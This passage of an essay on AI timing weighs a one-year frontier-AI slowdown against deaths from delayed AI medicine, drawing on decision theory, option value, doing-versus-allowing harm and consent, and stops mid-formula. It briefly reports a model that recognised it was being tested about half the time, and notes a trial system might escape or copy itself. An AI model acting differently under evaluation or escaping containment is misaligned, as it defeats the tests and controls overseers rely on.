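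William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result needs special assumptions, including losses that grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. That assumption is odd. In the table, someone living on a tenth of today's income has a well-being of −3, which counts as worse than being dead under the formula. If we count only people now alive, extinction can't end more than about 8 billion lives, so the expected loss is finite.

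Weitzman's concern about limited data still matters for AI, because people are unsure of the probability itself. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. Their average is 2.1%, which is 21 times the figure they think most likely. They shouldn't ignore the higher figure just because they think it is probably wrong.

The usual objection is that tiny probabilities then decide everything. For someone who counts a billion years of future generations, a one-in-a-billion fall in risk is enough to justify a year's delay, yet nobody can tell such a fall from an equally tiny rise. Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off would avoid this, but it could also mean ignoring a thousand separate risks of one in two million, which add up to about one in 2,000. The objection is strong against anyone who defends a delay only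 because it might help by a minute amount, but much weaker against someone who expects the delay to cut the risk from 10% to 9%.

### Why ignorance on both sides need not cancel

People also struggle to foresee the long-run effects of a delay. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, James Lenman (2000) imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman out of pity. Many generations later, Hitler is one of her descendants. Lenman argues that the effects we can foresee are tiny compared with those we can't, because many of our acts change who is later born.

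The unforeseeable effects may cancel out in some cases, since the woman's descendants could just as easily have included someone who prevented a war. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts this reasoning for simple cases, such as helping someone across a road, because every way the help could lead to disaster has an equally plausible opposite. She doesn't think it works for complex cases, where people have particular reasons to expect good effects, other reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, giving money for malaria nets saves children's lives, but it also affects the size of future populations, which could be good or bad.

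A slowdown in AI is a complex case because it might give safety researchers the time they need or hand the lead to careless developers. Suppose the evidence is compatible with anything from a fall of two percentage points in the risk to a rise of one. The effect of a delay, in expectation, could then be anything from 160 million lives saved to 80 million lost. If a version of the delay saved another million people for certain, the range would run from 161 million saved to 79 million lost, and we still couldn't tell whether it was better than no delay. If the possibilities really cancelled out, the extra million would make that version clearly better.

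Some accelerationists, like Barnett, respond to this uncertainty by counting only people alive today. That is reasonable for questions about the distant future, but it doesn't remove the risk of extinction from the comparison, because extinction would kill them too. The effect of delay on that risk over the next few years is also uncertain.

Advocates of delay conclude instead that if nobody can foresee where AI will lead, we should avoid steps we can't take back. Accelerationists can reply that delay has unpredictable effects too, such as changing which country leads in AI, so it isn't a neutral default. They can add that a policy based on a 51% chance of doing good might have to be reversed after the next study. The argument for delay is stronger if people would learn a lot by waiting.

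### Ranges, break-even points and safer options

An assessor who doesn't trust any single probability can still work with ranges. On the earlier estimates, a year's delay causes between 1.2 million and 30 million deaths from late cures, so it must lower the risk by between 0.015 and 0.4 percentage points to break even for people now alive. If every credible estimate of the reduction were above 0.4 points, nobody would need to agree on the exact figure to conclude that the delay more than breaks even.

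In a similar example from Sunstein, a rule that costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits is worth adopting whatever the odds within that range. The method fails when the ranges of costs and benefits overlap, as they do for AI, because a delay might remove several percentage points of risk or add some. But it still shows which disagreements matter. Two people who both expect a delay to remove two points of risk don't need to argue about how fast clinical trials could go, but they would if they both expected it to remove 0.1 points.

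Another method, minimax regret, measures how far each option falls short of the best choice in each situation and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The table gives the shortfalls in millions of lives, using the earlier estimates of AI medicine. The exemptions are assumed to cut the optimistic pass-through from 0.8 to 0.2 without making the delay less effective.

| Situation | No delay | One-year delay | One-year delay with medical exemptions |
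|---|---|---|---|
| AI medicine is very effective and the delay doesn't change the risk | 0 | 30 | 7 |
| AI medicine achieves little and the delay removes one percentage point of risk | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| AI medicine is very effective and the delay adds one percentage point of risk | 0 | 110 | 87 |

If only the first two situations are realistic, the delay with exemptions is the best choice, because its largest shortfall is 7 million lives. If the third is realistic too, going ahead is best, with a largest shortfall of 79 million compared with 87 million. So somebody has to decide which situations to take seriously, even when using a rule without probabilities. In this example, the most important question is whether a delay could raise the risk by helping careless rivals.

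Some measures reduce the losses whichever situation turns out to be real. Medical exemptions do so as long as they don't let dangerous general models through. Better protection against the theft of models makes it harder for a rival to catch up during a delay. Faster approval of clinical trials would help patients at any speed of AI development. The economists Chisholm and Clarke, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call such measures "dual purpose" policies because they do some good even if they fail in their main aim. A government could start on faster trials and better security now, before anyone settles how dangerous AI is.

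## Waiting in order to learn, and whether a delay can be undone

Someone who can't trust today's probabilities may be able to get better ones by waiting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed how this affects irreversible decisions. Suppose a company wants to dam a valley. It can wait and build the dam next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. If people will know more next year about what the valley is worth, building now gives up the chance to act on that knowledge. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value". It can make a dam worth postponing when the expected benefits slightly exceed the costs, even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes.

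### Launch now, or test for a year

Suppose developers have built a superintelligence that has a 1% chance of being unsafe, in which case launching it would kill all 8 billion people. They can launch it today, or test it for a year and use the results to decide whether to launch. Unlike the safety research in the earlier estimates, the testing doesn't make the system any safer.

Launching today causes 80 million deaths in expectation. If the developers wait and the test is perfect, they cancel an unsafe system and avoid all those deaths. In the other 99% of cases they launch a safe system a year late, and on the optimistic estimate of AI medicine 30 million people die for lack of cures. Waiting therefore saves about 50 million lives on balance.

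Real tests miss some dangers. Let *p* be the chance that the system is unsafe, *s* the share of unsafe systems that the test catches, and *D* the deaths that a year's delay causes. If the test never condemns a safe system, waiting is better when

*p* × *s* × 8 billion > (1 − *p*) × *D*

The table shows how good the test has to be.

| Chance that the system is unsafe | Share the test must catch if a year's delay causes 30 million deaths | Share it must catch if the delay causes 1.2 million |
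|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 37% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | Even a perfect test isn't worth the wait | 15% |

False alarms can reverse the result. Suppose the test catches every unsafe system but also wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and the risk is 1%. If each false alarm leads to one more year of testing, false alarms add only about 1.5 million expected deaths. If each leads the developers to shelve a safe system for another 40 years, they add about 59 million, and launching at once would have been better.

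Bostrom says the information from his own safety tests is worth nothing if the developers will launch no matter what they find. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, cites a similar warning from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that waiting preserves an option only if a meaningful decision follows. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes a case where it is doubtful that one did. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. The researchers who tested Astra found that it could tell it was in a test around half the time, and they told OpenAI they couldn't say whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. The test result doesn't seem to have changed that decision, though the pause did give OpenAI time to tighten its security.

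Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) applies the theory to climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so people who wait for better science before cutting emissions commit themselves to more warming. Waiting can be best if they learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and a tipping point may be close.

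One similar danger for AI is theft. In an interview summarised by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says there is a good chance that a very powerful model would leak or be stolen if its developer held it back for safety. He wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms now, until their security and alignment methods are good enough. Learning late also leaves earlier AI systems unprotected, as in Gan's model.

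### Adopting a technology gradually

A society can adopt a technology in some sectors before others, instead of launching it everywhere at once or waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. They give the example of schools, where teachers may be unable to get rid of language models even after finding that students learn less.

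Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes people more confident that none is. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

A sector should adopt the technology when

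Extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if a disaster comes

Here μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. At the start of the example, their product is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. The least dangerous sectors should adopt first, and the others should follow at an increasing pace as people become more confident that the technology is safe.

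The most surprising result is that it may be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, if the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. The first sectors should then adopt after about nine years instead of 18, but only 30% of sectors should have adopted by year 40, compared with 78% in the first case.

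In the model, faster improvement justifies slower adoption partly because harm is proportional to the technology's power, so faster improvement also means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more relative to the next few years, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total. When the possible harm is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption instead.

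The figures of 40 and 60 years are of little help in deciding when to launch a superintelligence. In the example, both technologies start out equally good, so early adopters would take a risk for almost no gain, and nobody dies while waiting. The paper is more useful for AI policy where it considers what regulators should do when companies bear only part of the harm and therefore adopt too early. A regulator who can't set a separate tax for each sector can still do some good by letting the safer sectors adopt freely and keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen. Exempting low-risk medical tools from a slowdown follows the same principle.

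The model also assumes that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can notice many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. But if ten years passed without anyone building a superintelligence, we would learn very little about whether one would be safe.

### When people learn only by using it

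Some harms appear only once millions of people use a technology. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that this can be a reason to adopt AI faster. In his two-period model, using AI at full scale brings a benefit *b* each period, and if AI is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm before the second.

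Suppose AI has a benefit of 1, damage of 5 if it proves harmful, and a second period that counts for 90% as much as the first. If people could learn nothing, they should use AI only if the chance of harm is below 20%. Now suppose the chance is 25%, but they can learn by using AI and can stop if it proves harmful. They lose 0.25 × 5 − 1 = 0.25 on average in the first period, but have a 75% chance of finding that AI is harmless and gaining 1 in the second, which is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 today. Full use therefore gains 0.425 on average, while waiting gains nothing because people learn nothing from it.

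In general, if people can stop, full use is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below

(1 + δ)*b* ÷ (*d* + δ*b*)

where δ is the weight on the second period. With these numbers the limit is 32%. The table shows how widely people should use AI in the first period. (It corrects algebraic slips in Gans's 2024 manuscript, which prints a minus sign in the denominator above.)

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, and people can stop | Learning by use, but nobody can undo it |
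|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full use | Full use | Full use |
| 15% | Full use | Full use | 73% |
| 22% | None | Full use | 44% |
| 25% | None | Full use | None |
| 35% | None | None | None |

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes optimists more careful, because they can find out more before committing fully. It can make mild pessimists bolder, because a limited trial might show that the technology is safe. Gans contrasts this with learning in a laboratory, which requires no adoption and is never a reason to hurry.

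Gans's argument is strong for the harms that mainly concern him, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. A government that bans an AI tutor for five years won't find out how it affects children. But nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so for that risk the argument works only if weaker systems give warning of what stronger ones would do. They sometimes do, as when the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. A limited trial also has to stay limited, which is hard to guarantee with a system that might escape or copy itself.

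### A speed limit that follows the evidence

People learn both by waiting and by using a technology, and a regulator may not know how much a company has learned from either. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a policy that works well despite this. In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and scaling it up increases the benefit or harm.

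The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but she can't see what else it knows or how it is learning. She also doesn't know exactly what the company wants, only that it is at least as willing to gamble as society is, perhaps because it would keep most of the gains or because others would suffer much of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the scale she would choose if she ran the company herself and had only her own information. She raises it sooner after good news and holds it steady after bad news. The company pays no tax below the cap and can go as slowly as it likes.

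This speed limit gives the regulator the best possible worst case. If the company knows nothing that she doesn't, no policy can do better than the choices she would make herself. The speed limit never does worse than those choices on average. If the company stays below the limit, it must think holding back is worthwhile. Because it likes risk at least as much as society does, society should want it to hold back too.

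A tax might work better if the regulator guessed the company's knowledge and motives correctly. But the speed limit has another advantage, which is that she will never later find a replacement that is certain to do at least as well and might do better. A company therefore can't gain by speeding up or stalling in the hope that she will rewrite the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit is the only policy with both advantages, provided the technology has a finite number of levels.

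The guarantee holds even if the regulator knows little about the company, but the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is bad, and nobody has a reliable one. The model also has only one company and no foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should choose it and how to enforce it. In June 2026, a month before the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

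### Would a halted technology start again?

Option value favours delay only if people can end the delay. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of a halt lasting extremely long. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as useful as its supporters say.

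*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that AI advances because chips improve and investors spend more each year, and that this spending depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors, and restarting would be hard. According to an estimate quoted in *What happens if we have another AI winter*, the largest training run cost perhaps $3 million to $5 million in 2020, and at the recent rate of growth one would cost about $500 billion in 2030, more than technology companies could afford. If investment growth is about to end anyway, a pause now might use up its last years.

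Even if wolajacy is right about investors, better chips would keep making it cheaper to train a given model. So the argument supports the fear of a long delay more than the fear that nobody will ever build superintelligence.

A pause in research can end once scientists agree on safety rules, as happened with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. Researchers complied, and at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and soon began to relax them, and by 1982 it had approved insulin made by genetically modified bacteria.

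Nuclear power recovered much less well. American electricity companies had largely stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than expected. There was no national ban on new reactors, but regulators authorised no new construction between 1978 and 2012. The two reactors they then allowed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost, partly because the industry had lost experience. Japan had 54 reactors before the 2011 Fukushima accident and had restarted 14 of them by the end of 2024.

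Funding for AI research has collapsed twice. The Turkish think tank SETA, in *Trump’s tariffs and the prospects of a new “AI winter”*, dates the first collapse to the mid-1970s and the second to the late 1980s, with a boom in between. So investors and governments did come back, though not quickly. *The prospect of an AI winter* attributes both collapses mainly to disappointing results and argues that good results would have attracted money even in a downturn. That supports Grace, because investors would have much better reason to return to systems that already work. One researcher interviewed for National Magazine's *Could an AI winter happen again* says the first winter held research back less than it might have, since some funding was always available.

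These cases suggest that a halt is easier to end when it is short, covers only some of the work and leaves the experts in their jobs. The biologists' halt met all three conditions, and they wanted to resume. Whether people have substitutes also matters. Electricity companies could burn coal and gas instead of building reactors, but patients with an incurable disease have no other treatment. Although few of these patients could say which AI model would have cured them, they would press for a restart.

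Governments and companies can plan for the restart in advance. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals don't stop too. He admits that companies rarely act on evidence as ambiguous as a rival's reaction. In Astral Codex Ten's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, one character suggests "green lines" for an agreement between the United States and China. These are the safety measures that both governments would need to see before they let development continue.

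Some supporters of a pause want one that is hard to end. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes plans for a global pause that would ideally last decades, during which people might "fortify" it so that it could last indefinitely. Anyone who defends such a plan can't also argue that delay is easy to undo.

The estimate should include the chance that a pause gets stuck. Suppose a one-year pause has a 5% chance of lasting 21 years instead. Its expected length is then two years, so on the optimistic estimate of AI medicine it causes 60 million expected deaths instead of 30 million. To break even for people now alive, the pause has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points instead of 0.4. If a year's delay causes only 1.2 million deaths, doubling that number makes little difference.

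For someone who counts future generations, a permanent halt could be far worse. If humanity's future without superintelligence would be worth half as much as its future with a safe one, a 1% chance of never restarting is as bad as half a percentage point of extinction risk. Grace's strongest reply is that a halt would have to last a very long time to be permanent. A ban would have to survive every later government, and each generation would have a chance to reverse it.

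### People who die during the delay

Even a pause that ends on schedule is reversible only for humanity as a whole. Later patients still receive the delayed cures, but the people who died waiting for them have lost their lives as permanently as they would have in an extinction.

Patients who die during a delay get nothing from its option value. If a year of testing shows that a system is safe, the survivors can launch it with more confidence, but someone with six months to live loses a possible cure and dies before the results arrive.

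Extinction is irreversible, while a delay is partly reversible. A government that finds it has delayed a safe system can end the delay and prevent further deaths, but it cannot bring back the people who died because of the delay.

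## Who bears the risk and whether they have agreed to it

The calculations so far give a death from disease the same weight as a death caused by AI. Many people object that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, which would be a reason to go slower.

### Killing people and letting them die

On the philosopher Philippa Foot's influential account, as Fiona Woollard restates it, people do harm when their behaviour is part of the sequence of events that leads to it. They only allow harm when they could have interrupted the sequence but didn't. By this test, developers whose AI kills people do harm, even if they didn't intend it and it was unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that a poisoner kills her victim even if the poison had a 20% chance of failing.

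A developer whose AI system kills people has killed them even if holding back would have saved nobody. This matters because developers sometimes say that a rival would build the same system anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Frances Howard-Snyder, in which an SS officer tortures someone to death, but a colleague would have done it if the officer had stayed at home. The officer is still a killer, and Howard-Snyder thinks his act is no less wrong because the colleague would have done the same.

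Quinn (1989) argues in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction because people have a stronger right not to be harmed than to be helped. But he thinks killing someone and letting someone die can be equally bad when neither is justified. If Quinn is right, developers need a stronger reason to risk causing a death with AI than to let someone die of disease, even though the death caused by AI is no greater a loss.

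James Rachels doubted that the distinction between killing and letting die matters in itself. He compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with one who comes to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people see little moral difference between the two men. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, asks whether the way someone acts on one occasion could matter more than the whole of another person's life.

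Frances Kamm offers an example that supports the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander could divert it so that it kills five others instead. If doing and allowing were morally the same, she could decide by tossing a coin, but it seems clear that she must leave the trolley alone. This is good evidence that the distinction can break a tie, but it doesn't show how many extra lives the distinction can outweigh, which is McMahan's question.

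On the optimistic estimate of AI medicine, a year's delay must lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to break even for people now alive. If developers must save two lives to justify each one they take, that threshold falls to about 0.2 points, and if they must save five, it falls below 0.1.

However, the people who might die in a failed AI launch might also live much longer after a successful one, whereas the people the bystander would kill in the trolley example gain nothing from her decision. A surgeon may cause a patient's death without wronging anyone, because the patient agreed to the operation, but the public has not agreed to the risk that AI developers would be taking.

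### A regulator who blocks a cure

A government that imposes a delay is doing something, even though the distinction between doing and allowing harm seems to favour delay. Suppose a company has a drug that cures a fatal disease and a regulator bans it for a year. The disease kills the patients, but the regulator kept them from a treatment they would otherwise have had. Accelerationists can compare this to stopping a surgeon from operating, which most people would call harming the patient.

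The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Jonathan Bennett in which a benefactor phones her lawyer to cancel a regular payment, and a child starves as a result. Although she acted, she arguably only allowed the death, because the help she withdrew was her own. If a stranger had intercepted the payment, most people would say he had harmed the child. A government that stops funding medical research is like the benefactor, while one that bans a working drug is more like the stranger.

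A slowdown in general AI falls between these two cases. The government uses force against companies that want to go ahead, but the cures it delays don't exist yet, and patients have a weaker claim to them than to a drug already in a pharmacy. That claim gets stronger as the cures get closer, so someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within ten years has more reason to call a pause harmful than someone who expects little from it. Exempting medical tools from the slowdown would avoid the cases in which the government most clearly does harm.

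If blocking a cure counts as doing harm, then both sides need a strong justification, and the break-even point for a year's delay returns to about 0.4 percentage points. It might still be easier for a government to justify a harmful rule than for a company to justify a harmful product. Quinn observes that the police need less justification to enter a home without permission than ordinary citizens do. Governments also have authority to restrict people for public safety, and voters can remove them. But an American slowdown would also delay cures for patients in other countries, who cannot vote in American elections.

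### Asking eight billion people

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines sitting in a taxi with two family members when a bridge ahead starts to open. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström acknowledges that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but notes that it also puts far more lives at risk. The taxi driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, Häggström writes, has asked very few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking.

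In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse a treatment. If each of the world's eight billion people could veto superintelligence, nobody would ever build it. Such a veto would also have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer. Häggström accepts this objection to requiring everyone's consent. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals can't opt out.

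Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says no country has held such an election. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström calls consent from a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable condition for building superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Bostrom could fairly answer that he was calculating which launch date would be best for people, not who may choose it. But a person can refuse an operation that would be good for them, so his calculations can't replace consent.

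No institution could hold a vote of the whole world. If one did and 60% voted for a launch, 3.2 billion people would still face the risk without having agreed to it. Voters would also need to know how much risk they were agreeing to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström points out that if developers applied such a limit to each new model separately, humanity would probably be extinct after a few dozen models. Voters would therefore have to approve a total risk, which nobody can reliably estimate.

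People who are dying now haven't consented to a delay either. Häggström's proposal requires a majority vote before anyone may launch but allows waiting without one. The roughly 62 million people who will die in the next year are less than 1% of the population, so they would lose almost any vote on the subject, however much they wanted AI to come sooner.

Advocates of delay can reply that a dying woman may accept a dangerous operation for herself, but not one that could also kill everyone else in the hospital. This reply is strong if the risk to the others is anywhere near Hubinger's 10%, but it would be much weaker if the risk were one in a billion, because people routinely impose small risks on each other without asking.

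### When it is fair to put someone else at risk

Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that the right can't be absolute, or nobody could drive a car. He thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of sharing risks and benefits that works to that person's advantage. This test requires neither a veto nor a vote. Road traffic can pass it, because drivers endanger each other but also benefit from being able to drive. A factory that makes a town richer but poisons one street fails, however large the total gain, unless the people on that street are better off too.

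AI development today would probably fail Hansson's test. A few companies decide how much risk everyone faces, and no agreement ensures that people in poor countries will share in the cures or the income. Developers could come closer to passing by guaranteeing that share and by not taking risks merely to stay ahead of a rival.

A delay also has to be justifiable to the people it puts at risk. It makes someone with a fatal disease more likely to die so that other people will be safer. A government could give that patient something in return, such as faster clinical trials or earlier access to experimental drugs, but that wouldn't fully compensate a patient whom only a more advanced AI could have saved.

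There may be no launch date that benefits everyone, because the best date for an 80-year-old may be decades too early for her grandson.

### Who gains from an early launch

Bostrom says people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people should. The old and the sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. People whose lives are hard have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

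The table shows how much people's interests can differ. It applies Bostrom's timing formula to individuals, assuming that safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year and that a successful launch would extend lives to 1,400 years. The ages are approximate and refer to rich countries.

| Chance of dying, at a yearly rate of | Roughly who | Should want to launch once the AI risk is below |
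|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | A healthy 30-year-old | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | Someone in their fifties | 4% |
| 5% | An 80-year-old | 32% |
| 50% | Someone with an advanced fatal illness | 82% |

If the risk were 10%, only people whose death rate was above about 1.25% a year should want to launch at once. In rich countries, people reach that rate in their sixties. Most people alive are much younger, so if everyone voted only to extend their own life, Häggström's majority vote would probably favor waiting. Older people might therefore object to the vote.

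Populations in poor countries are younger, which is a reason to wait. But life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower there than in the richest countries. Bostrom reports that, despite being younger, people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, which is a reason to go faster. They would benefit from speed only if the cures reached them, and even Amodei doesn't take that for granted.

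### Does helping the worst off mean going faster?

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch than his main models do, because the people who most need speed are often already worse off.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching a year sooner would give one person in ten another five years of life on average and take one year from each of the other nine. The ten people would lose a net four years, so waiting would be better. If the person who gains is very ill and her years count double, her gain rises to ten and outweighs the loss of nine.

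The result depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom thinks it is plausible to count people with few years left as badly off, which favours speed. He rejects the idea that people are better off just because they have already lived longer. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. Bostrom thinks the 10-year-old's claim is no stronger, because both would have equally short lives without the treatment.

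He also considers the view, which he calls the "full cup", that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. This view favours a considerably later launch, because most of the centuries that superintelligence might add to a life would be worth little, and a failed launch would mainly harm the young, who haven't had their 70 years. An 80-year-old would have little to lose from a failed launch and little to gain from living longer.

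Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now often brings pain, illness and loneliness, which medicine after superintelligence might remove. He adds that many old people value living longer even in today's conditions. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

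This is a good reply to the view that life after 70 has little value, but someone can accept the reply and still think the young have a stronger claim to extra years. If one dose of a drug would give either a 20-year-old or an 80-year-old another 20 years, many people would give it to the 20-year-old, who has lived far fewer years.

Prioritarians also have to decide whether to compare people's prospects or how their lives turn out. Bostrom compares how long people can expect to live without AI. If we compare how lives turn out instead, many of the worst off would be children and young adults killed in a failed launch. Most people who die during a delay have lived much longer. A prioritarian who cares about how lives turn out could therefore favour waiting if the delay makes a failed launch less likely.

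### What people say they want

Polls give some idea of whether people would consent to the risk, though they can't provide that consent. 80,000 Hours reported in 2026 that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. According to Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), the Pew Research Center found that 16% of Americans expected AI to be positive for society, 40% expected it to be negative, 31% expected equal amounts of good and bad, and 13% were unsure.

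These figures weaken the claim that the American public supports the race, but they don't show that it supports a year's pause. Pew's figures concern AI's effect on society rather than its speed, and a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to wait longer for a cancer drug. A better survey question would describe a particular slowdown and give estimates of the deaths it might cause and prevent. Americans are also only about 4% of the people who would face the risk.

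The computer scientist Emma Pierson has more at stake in the choice than most people. In June 2026, aged 35, she wrote *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* for The Atlantic. She carries a mutation that gives women a one in four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40. Her mother developed the disease at 45, and Pierson had her ovaries removed a few weeks before she wrote the article. Amodei was once her mentor, and she says this would be an excellent time for a superintelligent AI to cure cancer, but she still hopes that such an AI will be delayed.

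One reason is that she doesn't expect it to cure cancer soon, because, like Teslo, she doubts that AI can rush clinical trials. She also thinks that doctors and scientists aren't yet making full use of the AI they have. The other reason is that institutions aren't ready. Anthropic feared that people might use its model Fable 5 to make biological weapons, so it released the model with most basic questions about biology blocked. This made it less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. Days later, the American government barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic shut it down completely.

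Pierson's essay is good evidence that someone who badly needs a cure can still want AI to slow down. It is weaker evidence that patients would give up a cure for safety, because she doubts that faster AI would bring one in time. She writes that if curing cancer were the only result of more powerful AI, she would cheer for it. A patient with months to live who shared Amodei's optimism might well choose differently, and Pierson can't consent on that patient's behalf.

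Her own consent is also conditional. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she would wait longer for medical advances if society used the time to deal with AI's effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance and war. If companies instead used a pause to stockpile chips for the next race, she would be accepting a higher risk of cancer for very little benefit.

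## A one-year slowdown worked through with numbers

People need an estimate of how many deaths a slowdown might cause and prevent before they can say whether they would accept it. Suppose the United States and China agree on rules that delay every level of frontier AI capability by one year. The rules exempt specialised medical models, and safety researchers use the extra year.

### The inputs

In the table, measured inputs come from censuses, registers and surveys. Estimated inputs are calculations or informed judgements. Assumed inputs are numbers chosen for the example.

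| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 8.2 billion | Measured |
| Deaths a year | 62 million | Measured |
| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | 30% | Assumed |
| Pass-through | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Extra years for each person saved | 15 | Assumed |
| Years lost by the average victim of extinction | 40 | Estimated |
| Catastrophe probability without the delay | 10% | Estimated |
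| Share of that risk the year removes | A tenth or a hundredth | Assumed |
| Rise in other risks because of the delay | 0.1 percentage points | Assumed |

Even the measured inputs are slightly uncertain. The population figure comes from *The population of the world 2024* by INED, the French demographic institute, which notes that most of its figures for that year are still estimates. Schumacher and colleagues give a range of 59.0 to 61.1 million for deaths in 2023. Differences of a few per cent hardly matter here, because some of the other inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten.

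The 30% combines the treatable share with the share of patients reached. Heart diseases caused 32% of deaths in 2023 and cancers 18%, according to Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*. AI would therefore prevent 30% of deaths if it led to remedies that prevented three in five deaths from these diseases and no other deaths. With a pass-through of 0.5, a one-year slowdown delays these remedies by six months.

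Naghavi and colleagues estimate that the average age at death is about 63, so 15 extra years would take the average patient to 78. That is plausible for ordinary cures, though a child would gain far more and a frail 85-year-old far less. Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounding the result.

### How far the risk has to fall

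The delay breaks even, counting lives, when

Fall in catastrophe probability = deaths from late cures ÷ world population

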